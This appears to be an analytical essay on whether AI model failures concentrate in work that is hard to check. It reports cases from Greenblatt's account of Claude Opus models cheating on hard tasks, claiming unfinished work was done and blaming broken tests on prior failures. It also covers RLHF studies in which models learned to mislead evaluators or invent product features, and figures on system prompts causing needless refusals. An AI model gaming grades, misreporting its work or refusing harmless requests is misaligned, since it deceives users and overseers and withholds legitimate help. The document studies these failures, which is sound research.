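### Em dashes

Users had long complained that ChatGPT overused em dashes. In November 2025 Sam Altman announced that if users told ChatGPT in their custom instructions not to use them, "it finally does what it's supposed to do!" Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that Altman called this a "small-but-happy win" and that the company confirmed the change in a post on Threads. Particle.news' *OpenAI Lets ChatGPT Skip the Em Dash via Custom Instructions* notes that OpenAI had added a user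 preference but had not removed the dashes by default. Some users who set the preference still found an occasional dash.

The complaint covers two flaws. One is the habit of using em dashes too often, which, like the goblins, shows only across many answers.

The other flaw is ignoring a direct request. Anyone who has read the instruction can see the violation in a single answer, and a one-line program can detect it with certainty. Under a strict reading of the verification claim, this flaw should have been among the first corrected, but it persisted until three years after ChatGPT's launch. One possible cause is a gap in coverage, since raters may rarely have judged answers alongside a standing request about punctuation.

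The occasional stray dash is easier to explain. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the model would normally use an em dash, and the instruction stops it 99% of the time at each. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

A user would then see a dash in nearly one answer in five, even from a model that obeys almost perfectly. OpenAI announced a correction of the second flaw, or most of it. The first flaw remained for everyone who had not changed their settings.

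### Training and instructions

A tester can check whether a developer has removed a habit or only suppressed it by taking away the instruction against it and seeing whether the habit returns. ChatGPT's em dashes return by design, and Codex's goblins also returned when users switched off the instruction against them. GPT-5's lower sycophancy should remain without an instruction, because the change was in the model's training, but OpenAI's figures don't include this test.

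In the test reported in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 assisted with about 5 in every 1,000 harmful requests when it had the system prompt and 53 when it didn't. Much of the good behaviour that a claude.ai user sees therefore depends on the prompt's instructions, and a company that builds its own product on the model without those instructions gets a noticeably different assistant.

The same instructions made all four Claude models refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the rate rose from zero to 3.4 in 1,000. In practice, far more people ask sensitive questions for good reasons than for harmful ones, which makes the tradeoff less favorable than it would be if the two were equally common. If one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, then among 100,000 sensitive requests the system prompt prevents about 49 harmful answers and causes about 337 needless refusals, or seven for each harmful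 answer prevented. That may still be worthwhile, depending on how serious the harm is. Training that helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones could prevent harmful answers without adding needless refusals.

Developers use instructions to correct flaws because they can change one in hours, while a new round of training takes weeks or months. But the quick fix may become permanent. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with this by updating claude.ai's system prompt, and said it was also working on the problem in training. In the September card, suicide and self-harm was still one of the areas where the system prompt helped Fable 5.1 most. Three months may not have been long enough to change the next model's training, a problem OpenAI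 also had when it released GPT-5.5 and the model still mentioned goblins.

### Tests that developers choose to publish

All of these series share a selection problem, because developers publish tests for flaws they already know about. A set of system cards can therefore show every listed flaw declining while new flaws, such as the goblins, go unmeasured.

How developers build their tests can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks in the GPT-6 Astra card around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of requests, but their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of the old model's mistakes, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is better overall. Similarly, OpenAI says it expected older models to do badly on its jailbreak prompts because the prompts were designed to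 defeat them. If it chose its harmless requests in the same way, some of Astra's apparent improvement on over-refusal comes from that selection.

Developers also tend to stop publishing a test's results once their models pass it. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said its recent models were close to perfect on its standard test of forbidden content and that it planned to stop publishing the results. By GPT-6 Astra, it was reporting results on a harder set instead. This is reasonable, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But if the flaw returned after seeming to be fixed, outsiders would not see it. The harder test can also make an improving model look as bad as its predecessors, so the public record would understate progress.

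### Known flaws in new releases

The GPT-5 figures show how far a visible flaw can shrink once a developer measures it and includes that measure in the reward. Developers don't always do this before release. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, Altman said OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted, a fault that had seemed to be gone. The post describes user feedback as mostly negative. That feedback is a weak measure of how common the fault is, because people with complaints may be more likely to write, though Altman's own remark makes the complaints harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz suggests that Astra is very good at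 pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user meant. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for a model this capable.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had predicted that companies would not deploy models that were obviously misaligned or that cheated to get high scores, because the behaviour would be fairly easy to train away or reduce. Greenblatt recalled this prediction in a reply in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, 2026), and now considers it wrong.

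The prediction could have failed because the flaws were hard to remove or because companies didn't try hard enough. Greenblatt's other changes of mind give some support to each explanation. The results of training have been more predictable and controllable than Greenblatt expected, and people at AI companies report that most bad behaviour has mundane causes. But the companies seem less competent than expected, and their training messier and harder to intervene in. Greenblatt now thinks that reducing the risk of misalignment at a given level of capability is technically easier than it once seemed, but that the world is handling it worse.

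The release records fit that judgment fairly well. They support the second reading as a claim about what developers can do, since needless refusals and flattery both decreased a great deal when developers changed the data or the reward. They give much less support to the idea that developers will fix a flaw by the next release because they have seen it. Greenblatt's evidence shows how companies treat flaws they know about, but it applies less clearly to easily detected flaws, because an ordinary rater might miss some of the cheating.

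## Whether failures concentrate in work that is hard to check

On its comparative reading, the verification claim is that failures are more common, or worse, where checking is hard. Testing this requires comparing visible flaws with the ones people miss.

### Why a simple count misleads

Counts of reported flaws can greatly overstate the share that are easy to see. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes that are easy to see and 300 that are hard to see, and users notice and report 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. They will report 90 easy ones and 30 hard ones, so the easy ones will make up three-quarters of the reports but only a quarter of the mistakes. Research can have the opposite bias, because people who study deception choose tasks where evaluators are likely to be fooled.

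A second confounder is that hard-to-check work is usually also hard to do. Anyone can check a three-line email, and a model rarely gets one wrong. A research project is hard both to check and to do, so if a model does it badly, the cause may be a lack of ability rather than feedback that rewarded the wrong thing.

A fair test would keep the task and the model the same, change only how well evaluators can check the answers, and measure both visible and hidden flaws.

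### Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus

In April 2026, Greenblatt described many failures of the kind the comparative reading predicts, mostly from work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mainly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary programming, and where a program could not easily check the result.

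In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure code so that it would allow interruptions at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but it never switched the code over to them, added the interruptions or did any of the testing it had planned. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. The model's summary called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it admitted it had not.

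Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated more. On some kinds of very hard task, it cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt once had several copies try to improve a score in parallel, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. The model's description did not make clear that one approach got its high score by blatant cheating, though the model acknowledged this as soon as Greenblatt asked.

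These admissions make the failures hard to classify. Checking the whole project would have taken hours, but one question was enough to find out that it was unfinished. A grader who always asked that question might catch many such cases, at least at first. Greenblatt warns that any particular check works less well once a system is optimising against it. He also found that even a required checklist did not always help, because Opus 4.5 sometimes said the checklist was complete when it wasn't.

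Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. One reader of the post explained that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. If work that only looks finished earns the same reward as finished work and takes less effort, training will tend to teach models to make their work look finished.

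One user, however, replied that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test in a program and then claimed that the test had already been failing. This failure occurred in work that was easy to check, since running the test on the old code would have shown whether the claim was true. An AI company employee argued that current models do not strategically cover up their mistakes and that they generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they do not strategically cover them up.

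Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they would almost disappear, even on tasks that were just as hard for the newer models. The problems that are easier to notice and measure should improve fairly quickly, partly because they make the products less useful to customers. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. If that forecast is right, the comparative reading will become more accurate over time, because developers will remove more of the visible flaws than of the others.

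The account is one person's experience and contains few counts. Greenblatt often ran the models unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and expected much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. The switch to Opus 4.6 coincided with a change in the kind of work, so the increase in cheating may not reflect a difference between the models. The hardest tasks to check were also the hardest to do, and Greenblatt says it was not always clear whether a failure came from poor alignment or a lack of ability.

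### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The best-known experiment on hidden failures is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

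The reading experiments used either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or a specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, specific reward model | Programming |
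|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and tested them slightly more, so they were not putting in less effort.

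Training also removed some visible faults. Before training, a wrong argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, the arguments were more consistent and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators tried, as the comparative reading predicts. However, the wrong programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic. An experienced programmer would notice this fault, but the automatic tests did not measure it.

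Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so the trained model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

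They gave the full passage to both models and switched to a newer Llama model that could reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Learning the task therefore required the passage, but the newer model or the other changes had stopped the decline in accuracy.

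Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They report that the original team defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often cannot read everything. That is a fair reason to limit the reward model's information, but not to hide the passage from the model that has to answer. Cutting the text made the questions harder to answer as well as making the answers harder to check, so the reading experiment cannot separate the two effects. This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems.

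The evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, and the critique does not dispute this. But it weakens the claim that a normal training setup would have the same effect.

### The same task with better-informed evaluators

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with a perfect grader, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less than before. The tasks and starting models were the same, so the imperfect reward probably caused much of the original effect.

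In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied when evaluators gave feedback. A chatbot advised a shopper who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the full specifications. Depending on the version of the training, the evaluator rated the chatbot either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met the shopper's needs.

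The result scored 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. With immediate ratings, a small Llama model earned very high ratings but an average score of −0.71, because it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With delayed ratings, the average was +0.18.

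An AI model played the evaluator during training, but 200 people then tested chatbots trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate satisfaction with the chatbots was similar, but they regretted far more of the decisions they made with the first one. This is the clearest evidence here that difficulty of checking can itself cause failures, because the chatbot's task did not get any easier. It also supports a point one reader made in reply to Greenblatt, that much work is hard to check now but will be easier to check later. For example, a strategy memo may be impossible to judge on the day it arrives but easy to judge six months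 later. The experiment covered only one kind of hidden failure, though, and did not measure whether the answers were padded or badly formatted.

Mahmoud and colleagues varied the accuracy of the AI grader instead, keeping the model, questions and rubrics the same. At each stage of training, they asked three stronger models whether the assistant deserved the credit it had newly earned on rubric items. In the medical runs, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Across the medical and scientific runs, the weaker grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits.

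The direction of a grader's errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against seven faulty graders while an exact grader scored every answer. Among four of the faulty graders, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when the grader was too ready to accept answers as when it was too ready to reject them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) summarises conflicting results on how much grading errors matter. In one study, errors in up to 20% of grades lowered the model's performance by less than a point, while in another, systematic errors delayed learning, stopped it early or made it collapse.

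For the purposes of training, an evaluator who believes a false claim makes the same kind of error as one who overlooks padding, but the two errors differ in how easily someone can correct them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audited answers reversed the trend. Any careful reader can audit answers for padding, but auditing medical claims takes an expert, and nobody yet knows the right answers to some research questions. Hidden flaws may therefore last longer even if training does not produce more of them.

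### Visible and hidden damage in the same run

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader reduced both conciseness, which is easy to see, and factual correctness, which takes expertise to check. On the judges' scale, conciseness fell about 3.4 times as far as factual correctness, so the loss of correctness was worse only if a point of correctness matters more than about 3.4 times as much as a point of conciseness.

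Most people would probably accept that weighting for medical advice. The AI judges may also have missed some factual errors, which would make the hidden damage look smaller than it was. But rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding unwanted material might have reversed the order without making anything easier to check. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the comparative reading. It does show that severe visible damage can occur alongside hidden damage, even with a fairly accurate grader.

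The experiments give moderate support to the claim that feedback training fails more often when evaluators find the answers harder to check. They do not establish that most failures, or the worst ones, occur in work that is hard to check. None of them measured how common easily detected and hard-to-detect flaws are in ordinary use. A developer could measure this by drawing 1,000 conversations at random, having ordinary raters list the faults they can see, and then giving experts as much time as they need to find the rest. Because one wrong drug dose may matter more than a thousand padded answers, the experts would also have to judge how much harm each fault could do.
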